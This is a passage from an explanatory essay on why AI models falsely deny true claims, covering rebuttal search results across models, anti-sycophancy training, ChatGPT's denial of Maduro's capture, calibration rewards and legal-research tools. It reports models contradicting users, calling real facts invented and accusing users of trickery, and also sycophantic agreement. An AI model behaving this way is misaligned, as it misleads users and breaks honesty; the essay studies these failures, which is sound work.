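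A plain "no" might have been an honest answer, since the question was whether the model remembered the article. The false denial is in the rest of the reply, where the model goes from not remembering the article to claiming that it is invented and accusing the user of trickery. If the model knew that the law has 85 articles, it could have inferred that Article 33 exists, even without knowing what the article says.

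### How common are unwarranted rebuttals?

Murray and colleagues ran the search on seven models and examined 75 of the resulting prompts and answers for each. The table shows how many of the 75 were unwarranted rebuttals:

| Model | Share of the 75 search results |
|---|---|
| TÜLU 3 | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% |
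| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% |

With 15 parallel searches of 5 to 15 rounds, the program would typically write between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts, and the 75 results come from the prompts that scored highest. The rates therefore don't measure how often the models wrongly contradict users in everyday use. Haiku's 52% means that the search found about 39 prompts that made it fail.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain. A low figure could mean that a model rarely makes this mistake, or that the search missed many of the prompts that trigger it. The program took its list of features from TÜLU 3's training questions, which may have made failures easier to find in that model.

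The failures were repeatable, however. For each of nine combinations of model and behaviour, the researchers reworded the top 45 prompts in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. The models typically failed in tens of percent of cases, only slightly less often than with the original wording.

Users of Anthropic's apps probably see fewer such failures. The main tests did not include a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. When the researchers added Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude, the failures became much rarer but did not disappear. This may be because the prompts describe good behaviour, or because adding any text helps, as it did with TÜLU 3.

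The figures are even weaker evidence about obscure regulations. Under the scoring instructions, an answer scores high if the model wrongly rejects something "it should definitely know" and low if the prompt concerns something ridiculously obscure. The Article 33 answer is therefore not typical of what the search was meant to find, despite its high score. Some answers that dispute a claim nobody can check also count as failures under the instructions. In one, which scored 73, a user described a PhD from Stanford, and the model replied that the names in the story were suspiciously generic.

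### When the user is right

In the lightning rod example, a model rejects a true premise in a question. Training against sycophancy can also make a model reject a correct answer that the user suggests. Beigi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions that the models had first answered incorrectly. They added a message in which the user suggested the right answer but expressed uncertainty, then counted how often the models accepted it.

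After fine-tuning on artificial examples of disagreement with users who were wrong, Llama 2 accepted the right answer in only 35.2% of cases, Mistral in 27.4% and Qwen2.5 in 46.7%. If an assistant trained this way mistakenly said "no" to a claimant who thinks that Mississippi offers the tax option, but isn't sure, the claimant would probably fail to change its answer.

Like recall, acceptance is a poor measure on its own, so it has to be read alongside how well the model resists wrong suggestions. For two of the models, the results were:

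| Method | Mistral: accuracy despite a user's error | Mistral: right suggestions accepted | Qwen2.5: accuracy despite a user's error | Qwen2.5: right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 9% | 61% | 8% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 24% | 27% | 22% | 47% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final answer | 31% | 36% | 37% | 50% |
| SMART | 43% | 65% | 50% | 80% |

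Models that were only told to reason accepted most suggestions, right or wrong. Fine-tuning on disagreement made them somewhat better at resisting errors and much worse at accepting corrections. We would expect this if the fine-tuning had mainly taught them to disagree and had done little to help them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Beigi and colleagues' method, SMART, did best on both measures. It searches for sequences of reasoning steps and estimates how much each step reduces the model's uncertainty about the right answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards the useful steps as well as a correct final answer. The results suggest that a model can learn to resist users' errors without becoming more likely to reject their corrections.

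The test has no figures for models that received neither training nor a reasoning prompt, so the exact harm from fine-tuning is unknown. The closest comparison is with models prompted to reason, but reasoning may itself make a model more willing to accept a user's suggestions. The models are also small and several years old, and every suggestion used the same expression of doubt. Larger models, or users who sound more certain, could produce different results.

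### Balanced training data

If one-sided examples teach a model to disagree, adding examples of justified agreement should help. Pandey (2026) included both kinds in the preference data for *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, to stop the models from learning to disagree every time. Each trivia question produced two prompts, one with a wrong answer from the user and one with a right answer, and both asked "Am I correct?" The preferred reply disagreed with the wrong answer and corrected it, and agreed with the right one.

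The DPO loss shows why this should work. Suppose a model learns only to favour disagreement, whatever the user's answer, and β times the margin reaches 2. If every pair rewards disagreement, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. If half the pairs reward agreement, the loss on those pairs rises to 2.13, and the average over all pairs becomes

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{-2})+\tfrac12\ln(1+e^{2})\approx 1.13$$

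This is worse than the 0.69 the model started with, so a general tendency to disagree no longer helps. The model can lower the loss only by responding differently to right and wrong answers.

Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B after training on about 1,000 pairs. These reductions do not prove that balancing prevented over-correction, because a model that disagreed with everyone would have a sycophancy rate of zero. Testing for over-correction would require measuring how often the trained models contradict users who are right. All the training prompts used one template, so a model might learn to distinguish true claims from false ones in that template and still reject true claims phrased another way.

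Pandey's other experiments may help to explain how a model can deny a fact it is able to judge correctly. Switching off a small set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while the model's accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Agreement with the user therefore depends partly on something other than the ability to judge facts. Training could plausibly push the same mechanism too far the other way, so that the model contradicts users without having learned anything false, though the experiment did not test this.

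Developers still need to teach models to correct people, because many models do it badly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in five languages. Each prompt contained a false statement and asked for search terms, study resources or academic papers about it. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, often so indirectly that readers could miss it.

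In a study with 300 crowdworkers, blunt corrections worked best for English and German speakers. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate 46.7% of the time after a blunt correction, compared with 28.7% after an indirect one. This gives developers a good reason to train models to correct users bluntly, but bluntness probably makes false denials more convincing too.

The researchers also tried starting the models' replies with "Wait a minute". This made the models push back more against false statements, but in some cases also against true ones. This drawback is similar to the one Beigi and colleagues found, although this method involves no training.

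### The denial of Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and Donald Trump announced the operation hours later (Fortune, 2026). A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine *Wired* asked the AI search service Perplexity and the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the attack. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes *Wired*'s account of the test.

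ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and denied both the invasion and the capture. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT then attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also denied the event, but Claude and Gemini did not.

*Wired* attributed the errors to outdated training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes that this fully explains them. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers infer that ChatGPT had failed to search the first time. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI does not disclose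 how ChatGPT decides when to search. Perplexity explained its own error differently, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use a weaker process.

Old data and a missing search explain why ChatGPT didn't know about the capture, but not why it denied that it had happened. A model whose data end in September 2024 has no evidence about January 2026, so it could have said that its information was too old to tell. Perplexity correctly stated that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it also stated that no invasion had taken place, for which it had no current evidence.

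The flat denial has at least three possible explanations, and no published evidence shows which is correct. One is that the model may have learned to rebut claims like this, since a question about a surprise invasion resembles the conspiracy theories and false premises that models learn to reject. The remarks about misinformation fit this explanation well. Murray and colleagues' scoring instructions raise a similar concern, that the models they tested may have had too much training against hallucinations and conspiracy theories.

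Another possible explanation is that the model failed to allow for the passage of time. In September 2024, it was correct to say that the United States had not captured Maduro. A model that treats its training data as a description of the present would repeat this even if it had never been trained to correct users. A third possibility is that training rewarded decisive answers, which could have led the model to answer "no" when it should have expressed doubt.

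The success of Claude and Gemini doesn't show what causes the false denials, because they may have searched the web. A better test would be to turn search off and ask the same model about real and invented events from after its training data ends, some dramatic and some dull. If it denied the dramatic events but answered "I don't know" about the dull ones, the denials would be less likely to come from a failure to allow for the time since its training. The model might still deny the dramatic events because they sound improbable, so OpenAI would also need to compare versions trained with and without examples of rejecting false claims.

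## Training models to report how sure they are

If rewards for decisive answers contribute to false denials, developers could also reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know an answer, or for stating accurately how likely its answer is to be right. Both changes can improve calibration a lot, but a model can score well under either while answering "no" to every question it can't judge.

### Credit for "I don't know"

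Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary tests encourage models to guess. Their argument has three premises:

1. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
2. A guess has some chance of being right, so on average it scores more than "I don't know".
3. Developers select and train models partly for high scores on such tests.

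They conclude that development favours models that guess. To support the first premise, they examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may score it below an answer that contains invented facts. The second premise is simple arithmetic. The third is plausible but harder to check, and they did not measure how much test scores influence the way models answer.

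Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its average score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The average score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. When *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as two.) A model that is 60% sure of "no" would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it does better to say "I don't know". A model that is 90% sure would average 0.6 and should answer.

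For yes-or-no questions, the threshold has to be above 50%. At 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so a blind guess scores the same on average as "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, tested the idea on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions, with instructions that stated how much credit they would get for abstaining. Credit of 75% for abstaining creates the same incentive as a three-point penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often when the stakes were higher, but not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time. For the three-point penalty, a score below zero means that over a quarter of the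 answers they gave were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated a penalty, the method raised every model's score. These results support their claim that scoring rules can discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard, though they don't show how often that happens.

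### A reward for accurate confidence

An abstention shows only that the model's confidence was below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train models to state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with every answer. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model gets a point for being right and loses the squared error of its confidence, which is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

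$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the average reward otherwise, so the model gets the most reward for an answer by stating the true probability that it is right. The average reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Suppose "no" has a 60% chance of being right. The average reward is 0.36 for "no, 60% sure", 0.24 for "no, 95% sure" and 0.16 for "yes, 40% sure".

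The reward needs to include the point for being right because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could lose nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one could encourage the same behavior even with the point included. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn zero.

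Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on more HotpotQA questions and on six other sets, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

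| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, plus a second model trained to judge its answers | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
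| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The second row is what we would expect from a model that always says it is 100% sure. Its ECE equals its error rate on both groups of questions, and its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR largely fixed this on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other sets it halved the ECE to 21 points, which is still large.

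RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the analysis and the reward separately on HotpotQA. Asking the ordinary model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without an analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence that the model states in its reasoning.

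### Why training needs examples of low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes, so if a model almost never writes "40% sure", training has few chances to reward it. Wang and colleagues show that training pushes a model toward any confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses that value. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers to mathematics questions came with a confidence below 50%.

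After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still reported mostly high confidence. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Wang and colleagues address this by adding a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 answers that were right. If 30% were right, the right answers get a target of 65% and the wrong ones 15%, so the average target across all 50 is still 30%. The researchers then select equal numbers of answers for each target so that the training data covers the whole range. They train the model on the confidence targets of all the selected answers, but on the reasoning in only the right ones.

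Adding this stage before RLCR lowered the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. As in Damani and colleagues' tests, calibration was much worse outside the subject of the training data.

An experiment on Gemma 3 4B failed when its training data had almost no examples with low target confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching wrong answers, the preregistered plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets.

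The model learned to state high confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to chance, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, the study had to stop there and count as a failure.

Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, as an exploratory step outside the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control version with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. The model had learned to separate its better answers from its worse ones, but not to state accurate probabilities. It almost always reported either 95% or 5% confidence, and both values were too extreme. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% confidence and 22% of the time at 5%.

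### Repairing a model after reward training

Supervised fine-tuning can also restore calibration after reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues took a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it further in three ways, with the same data. They measured confidence by answer probability. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". These are averages over seven tasks:

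| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly worked best. The other two methods also lowered the ECE, mostly because accuracy rose, but after DPO, confidence was slightly less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the results do not show whether the improvement would carry over to new subjects.

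The source of the training answers also affected accuracy. For mathematics problems, Xie and colleagues used correct solutions that the model had written itself, and its accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6%. When they used the solutions supplied with the data set, accuracy fell to 83.1%.

Better calibration made it easier to decide when to look something up. Before fine-tuning, raising the confidence threshold for a search from 10% to 90% increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidence between those levels. After fine-tuning, searching only when confidence was below 70% led to searches on 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

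Developers can also adjust a post-trained model's confidence without retraining, by using the base model as a reference. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a single temperature (the divisor in temperature scaling). When the two models give the same answer, the temperature brings the post-trained model's confidence close to the base model's. When they disagree, the base model's confidence applies to a different answer, so the method instead compares how support for each model's answer is spread over that model's later layers.

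On multiple-choice questions, this method lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 2.9% and that of Gemma-3-27B from 23.8% to 5.2%. It needs no answer key and doesn't change the model's answers. For Llama, a temperature fitted using the correct answers did only slightly better, with an ECE of 1.5%.

A temperature that works for one subject often fails for another. For example, a temperature fitted on general knowledge may be wrong for questions about state tax law. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* and therefore change the model itself, with training that discourages it from putting too much probability on one answer.

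Another remedy is the ceiling that Huang and colleagues put on the margin in DPO. The highest value they allow for βΔ is

$$M_{\max}=3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H}{\ln|V|}\right)$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the reference model's probabilities for the next token, and |*V*| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The fraction is 0 when the reference model gives one token all the probability and 1 when it gives every token the same probability, so the ceiling ranges from 3.8 in the first case to 1.4 in the second.

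This bounded form of DPO reduced confident errors most in Mistral-7B, by 35.3% after eight passes over the data. After a single pass, the reduction was between 2% and 11% in the four Mistral and LLaMA models tested, and in Qwen3-8B the bound made no real difference.

### How a calibrated model can deny everything

None of these methods requires a model to give a reasonable mix of "yes" and "no". Suppose developers train a model on 100 tempting claims, such as popular beliefs about what the law requires, and 80 of them are false. If the model can't tell which ones are false, its best response is to answer "no, 80% sure" to all of them. It will be right 80 times, so it will be perfectly calibrated, but it will deny all 20 true claims.

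Now suppose that users ask the same model about claims of which half are true. If it can't tell that the mix has changed, it will still answer "no, 80% sure", and it will be 30 points overconfident:

| | 80 of 100 claims are false | 50 of 100 claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| "No" answers that are right | 80% | 50% |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 30 points |
| Average RLCR reward | 0.64 | 0.16 |
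| Average score with a three-point penalty for errors | 0.2 | −1.0 |

On the training data, both scoring systems favour the denials. Under RLCR, the denials earn a reward of 0.64, the most a model can earn if it can't tell true claims from false ones. With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, "no" scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so abstaining would lower the model's average score.

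A model that can recognise true claims gets more reward by accepting them, up to an average of 1, so the training encourages it to use what it knows. But when it knows nothing useful, as with many obscure rules, its confidence reflects the mix of true and false claims in the training data. Including more true claims would help, as it does when training models to correct users, but only if the new mix resembles what users ask.

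If developers knew what share of the claims a model will be asked about are true, they could correct its confidence directly. When false claims outnumber true ones 4 to 1 in the training data but the two are equally common in use, the correction divides the odds of "no" by four. A model that had some evidence against a claim and was 89% sure of "no" (odds of 8 to 1) would then be 67% sure (2 to 1). For questions about little-known regulations, nobody knows what share of the claims are true, so developers can't tell how large the correction should be.

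### Do truthfulness data favour "no"?

The best evidence that real data can be lopsided comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025) in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a reply from the test's creators, acknowledges that a model could do well by picking the odd one out, because many of the answers paraphrase one another. That shortcut isn't directly connected to answering "no", so Turner's result alone does not show that the test favours denials.

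*Judging by the Cover* (2026) found such a connection in 790 pairs of answers from a version with one true and one false option per question. Among the true answers, 25% opened with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. An answer that opens with a negation is therefore true about 81% of the time (25/31), almost the same proportion as in the example of the 100 claims.

A simple classifier that used six features of style, including negations, hedges and length, picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without access to the question. Negation provided most of the signal, because the test is about misconceptions and the right response to a misconception is often to deny it.

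Models trained on these data learn the shortcut. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise true answers, then tested them on 131 questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, more hedged and opened with a negation. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After the researchers removed the pairs that contributed most to the imbalance, a classifier trained on the remaining 476 scored 45%. Five of the nine kinds of model they tested improved significantly.

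This experiment is good evidence that a truthfulness data set can teach a model to prefer answers that look like denials, although length and hedging contributed to the effect. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because it trained classifiers to judge answers rather than assistants to write them, and because TruthfulQA is primarily a test rather than training data. Other data sets have different shortcuts. In HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can recognise invented answers, the main clue is length.

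### Checking "yes" and "no" separately

An average over all answers can hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 100 "no" answers and 100 "yes" answers, all with 80% confidence. If 65 of the "no" answers and 95 of the "yes" answers are right, its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. But it is 15 points overconfident on its "no" answers and 15 points underconfident on its "yes" answers.

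Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it changes the confidence in both answers in the same way. A temperature of 2 would lower the confidence from 80% to 67%, which is nearly right for "no" but 28 points too low for "yes". The two answers need separate corrections, and developers can only discover this by measuring them separately.

The check should group questions by the model's answer, not by the right answer. Every "no" is wrong when the right answer is "yes", so even a perfectly calibrated model would look badly overconfident on those questions alone. Developers also need to measure recall, because the model that answers "no, 80% sure" to all 100 claims passes the separate check in training but has a recall of zero. A test would also have to vary the share of true claims to expose that model's overconfidence.

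None of the calibration studies discussed so far reports results separately for "yes" and "no" answers. Xie and colleagues included BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, among their seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ECE on BoolQ from 0.149 to 0.013, but they calculated it over both answers together, so the result doesn't show whether the model's "no" answers were as reliable as its "yes" answers.

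## Why "there is no such rule" is a hard claim to support

"Yes" and "no" need separate checks partly because they rest on different kinds of evidence. To support the answer that Mississippi lets claimants have state income tax withheld, an assistant needs one current provision that allows it. A claimant who doubts the answer can read that provision. If the option did not exist, the assistant would usually have no page to show her as proof.

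Sometimes a text supports "no" directly. Texas has no state income tax, so nobody has to search the Texas code for a way to withhold it. A statute can also forbid something outright or list the only permitted exceptions. Without such a text, supporting "no" requires searching everywhere the rule could be: the statutes, the regulations agencies issue under them, and the guidance on how agencies apply both.

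Hariri and Ho collected 1.8 million sections of statute from the 50 states and 2.2 million sections of regulation from 45 of them to accompany LaborBench, their set of questions about unemployment insurance. California's statutes alone run to nearly 160,000 sections. The collection lacks the other five states' regulations, so even a perfect search of it could not show that those states have no such regulation.

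### The closed-world assumption

Software often avoids the problem by treating whatever it cannot find as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977) introduced it in *On Closed World Data Bases* with the example of an airline's database. If the database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one can reasonably conclude that the flight doesn't, because the airline records all its flights. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question open.

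The closed-world assumption saves a lot of record-keeping. In another of Reiter's examples, a school has four teachers and three students, and its database lists only the four pairs, out of twelve possible, in which the teacher teaches the student. Under the open-world assumption, a search for teachers who do not teach student B returns no names, because the database has no entries for who doesn't teach whom. To answer every question of this kind, the school would have to enter the other eight pairs as negatives. Under the closed-world assumption, the four existing entries are enough to find the two teachers who don't teach B.

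Reiter was explicit that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain". An airline has that knowledge because it decides which flights exist, but an assistant does not decide what state law is, and neither its memory nor its search index is a complete register of rules. GPT-4o in effect applied the assumption to its own memory when it answered that the novelist Matt Cohen had not attended the University of Toronto, giving as its reason that it had no information that he had.

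The assumption can even produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that a certain rule is either in the statutes or in the regulations. The database doesn't prove that the rule is in the statutes, so the assumption implies that it isn't. By the same reasoning, the rule isn't in the regulations, which contradicts the recorded fact. Reiter gives an abstract version of this case and proves that such a contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database without "either-or" statements of this kind.

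The method works well within a closed set of rules. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) recount in *Confidently Wrong* that in 1986 Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program. It used a close relative of the assumption, called negation as failure, which treats a condition as false if the program cannot prove that it holds. That is safe for deciding whether someone is a citizen under the Act, as long as the program contains all the Act's routes to citizenship and all the relevant facts about the person. It would not be safe for deciding whether any British law gives that person a right to stay.

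### How much an empty search proves

When a search for a rule finds nothing, that is evidence that the rule doesn't exist. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the search's recall, which here is the share of existing rules it finds. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether a rule exists, the rule exists in 40 of them, and the search never reports a rule that doesn't exist. With 80% recall, the search finds 32 of the 40 existing rules and misses eight. It also finds nothing for the 60 rules that don't exist. Eight of the 68 rules it doesn't find therefore exist, so after a search finds nothing, there is still about a 12% chance that the rule exists.

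In general, if π is the probability that the rule exists before the search and *r* is the recall, then

$$P(\text{exists}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)}$$

With a recall of 29%, the same search misses 28.4 of the 40 rules on average, and the chance that the rule exists after an empty result is 32%. The search has barely moved it from the original 40%. The starting probability matters as much as the recall:

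| Recall of the search | Rule 10% likely beforehand | Rule 40% likely beforehand | Rule 70% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 7% | 32% | 62% |
| 80% | 2% | 12% | 32% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 3% | 10% |

To be 95% sure of "no" in the middle column, an assistant needs a search with a recall of about 92%. Searching again helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches with a recall of 80% each have a combined recall of 96%, which lowers the chance that the rule exists from 12% to about 3%. But if 15% of the rules exist only in regulations and both searches cover only statutes, their combined recall can't exceed 85%, and the chance that the rule exists stays at 9% or more however often the assistant repeats the search.

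By contrast, if a system raised no false alarms, a single hit would show that the rule exists, whatever the system's recall. Real systems do raise false alarms, but a reader can check a hit by opening the cited provision.

### Answering from memory, and with five documents

LaborBench tests how models answer these questions with little or no help. Its questions and answers come from the 2023 edition of the U.S. Department of Labor's survey of unemployment laws. Hariri and Ho tested only models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

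Of the three models that answered the yes-or-no questions without retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best accuracy (56.4%), despite a recall of only 11.4%. DeepSeek V3 had 53.4% accuracy and 67.3% recall, and GPT-4o mini had 51.1% accuracy and 75.8% recall. The scores imply that "yes" was the right answer to about 42% of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have been about 58% accurate, better than all three models.

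About 42% of Gemini's "no" answers were wrong, which matches the share of questions where the rule existed, so a user learned nothing from a "no". The other two models more often made the opposite mistake of saying a rule existed when it did not, so models here don't always lean toward "no" when they don't know, either.

Retrieval led the models to deny far fewer existing rules. Hariri and Ho used a search program to pick the five most relevant passages and gave the models the full sections that contained them. Average recall rose from 52% to 81%, while precision, the share of "yes" answers that were right, rose only from 45% to 57%. The models still often mistook a related provision for the one in question.

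In a further test, the models had to cite the most relevant of the retrieved sections or say that none was relevant. They chose "none" almost a fifth of the time, and recall in those cases was 12%, meaning that they affirmed only 12% of the rules that did exist. The prompt had told them to infer "false" if no citation seemed relevant, so they were mostly following an instruction to make the closed-world assumption.

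An empty result can mean that the search missed the right section, or that the model failed to recognise it. Hariri and Ho checked a random sample of 30 outputs by hand. The right section was among the five sections retrieved in 93% of them, but the models cited it in only 73%. The sample is small, but it suggests that recognising the right section was harder than finding it.

### Tools built for legal surveys

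Lawyers can buy tools that compare the laws of all 50 states. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, from LexisNexis and Westlaw, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. They also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build. STARA splits a state's code into provisions, attaches the definitions and cross-references each depends on, and has a language model judge every provision that passes a keyword filter. This is much closer to a complete search than reading five sections, but it is also much slower. Surveying 50 states on one question takes about 3.3 hours if STARA processes them one after another.

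The last column of the table shows how often a "no" from each tool was wrong according to the government's survey. This column is not in the paper, but it follows from the other scores.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | "No" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | about 36% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | about 16% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | about 11% |

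Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules that existed. More than a third of its "no" answers were wrong, close to the 32% in the worked example. Its answers also depended on how many states it surveyed at once. Afane and colleagues compared a survey of all the states with surveys of three states at a time, using 24 questions about groups that states leave out of unemployment insurance, such as elected officials and members of the National Guard. With the smaller surveys, half the answers changed, eight from "no" to "yes" and four the other way, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who ran only the full survey would not have known that a narrower request would find more rules.

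Westlaw AI erred toward "yes", producing 596 false positives, against 97 for Lexis+ AI and 181 for STARA. One question was whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, Westlaw AI answered "yes" and cited provisions on recovering food stamps and on child support, neither of which allows the deduction. One provision is enough for a "yes" only if the tool has interpreted it correctly. Westlaw AI also limited queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context explaining each question, which may have contributed to the errors.

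Afane and colleagues say that both commercial tools did worse than a program that always answers "yes". They make the comparison with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The paper gives two figures for the always-yes program, 73% in the text and 0.67 in the results table. Neither fits the rest of the data. The other scores imply that "yes" was right for about 42% of the questions, which would give the always-yes program an F1 of about 0.59. Lexis+ AI, at 0.41, is below all three figures. Westlaw AI, at 0.64, is below the paper's two figures but above 0.59, so the claim that it did worse than the always-yes program is doubtful.

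### Rules that the government's lawyers missed

When STARA reported a rule that was missing from the Department of Labor's survey, Afane and colleagues read the statute it cited. Of the 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real provisions that the government's lawyers had left out. Another 44 were reasoning errors, and in the remaining two STARA had cited the wrong state's law. Correcting the survey's omissions raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

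For example, the survey listed ten states that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits, or that have a law authorising such a programme. STARA found nine of these and five the survey did not list. Of those five, Maryland and Vermont had active programmes, California and Washington had laws but no active programmes, and Minnesota had a scheme under another name that the researchers judged equivalent. In Michigan, the survey had missed nine provisions across 31 questions.

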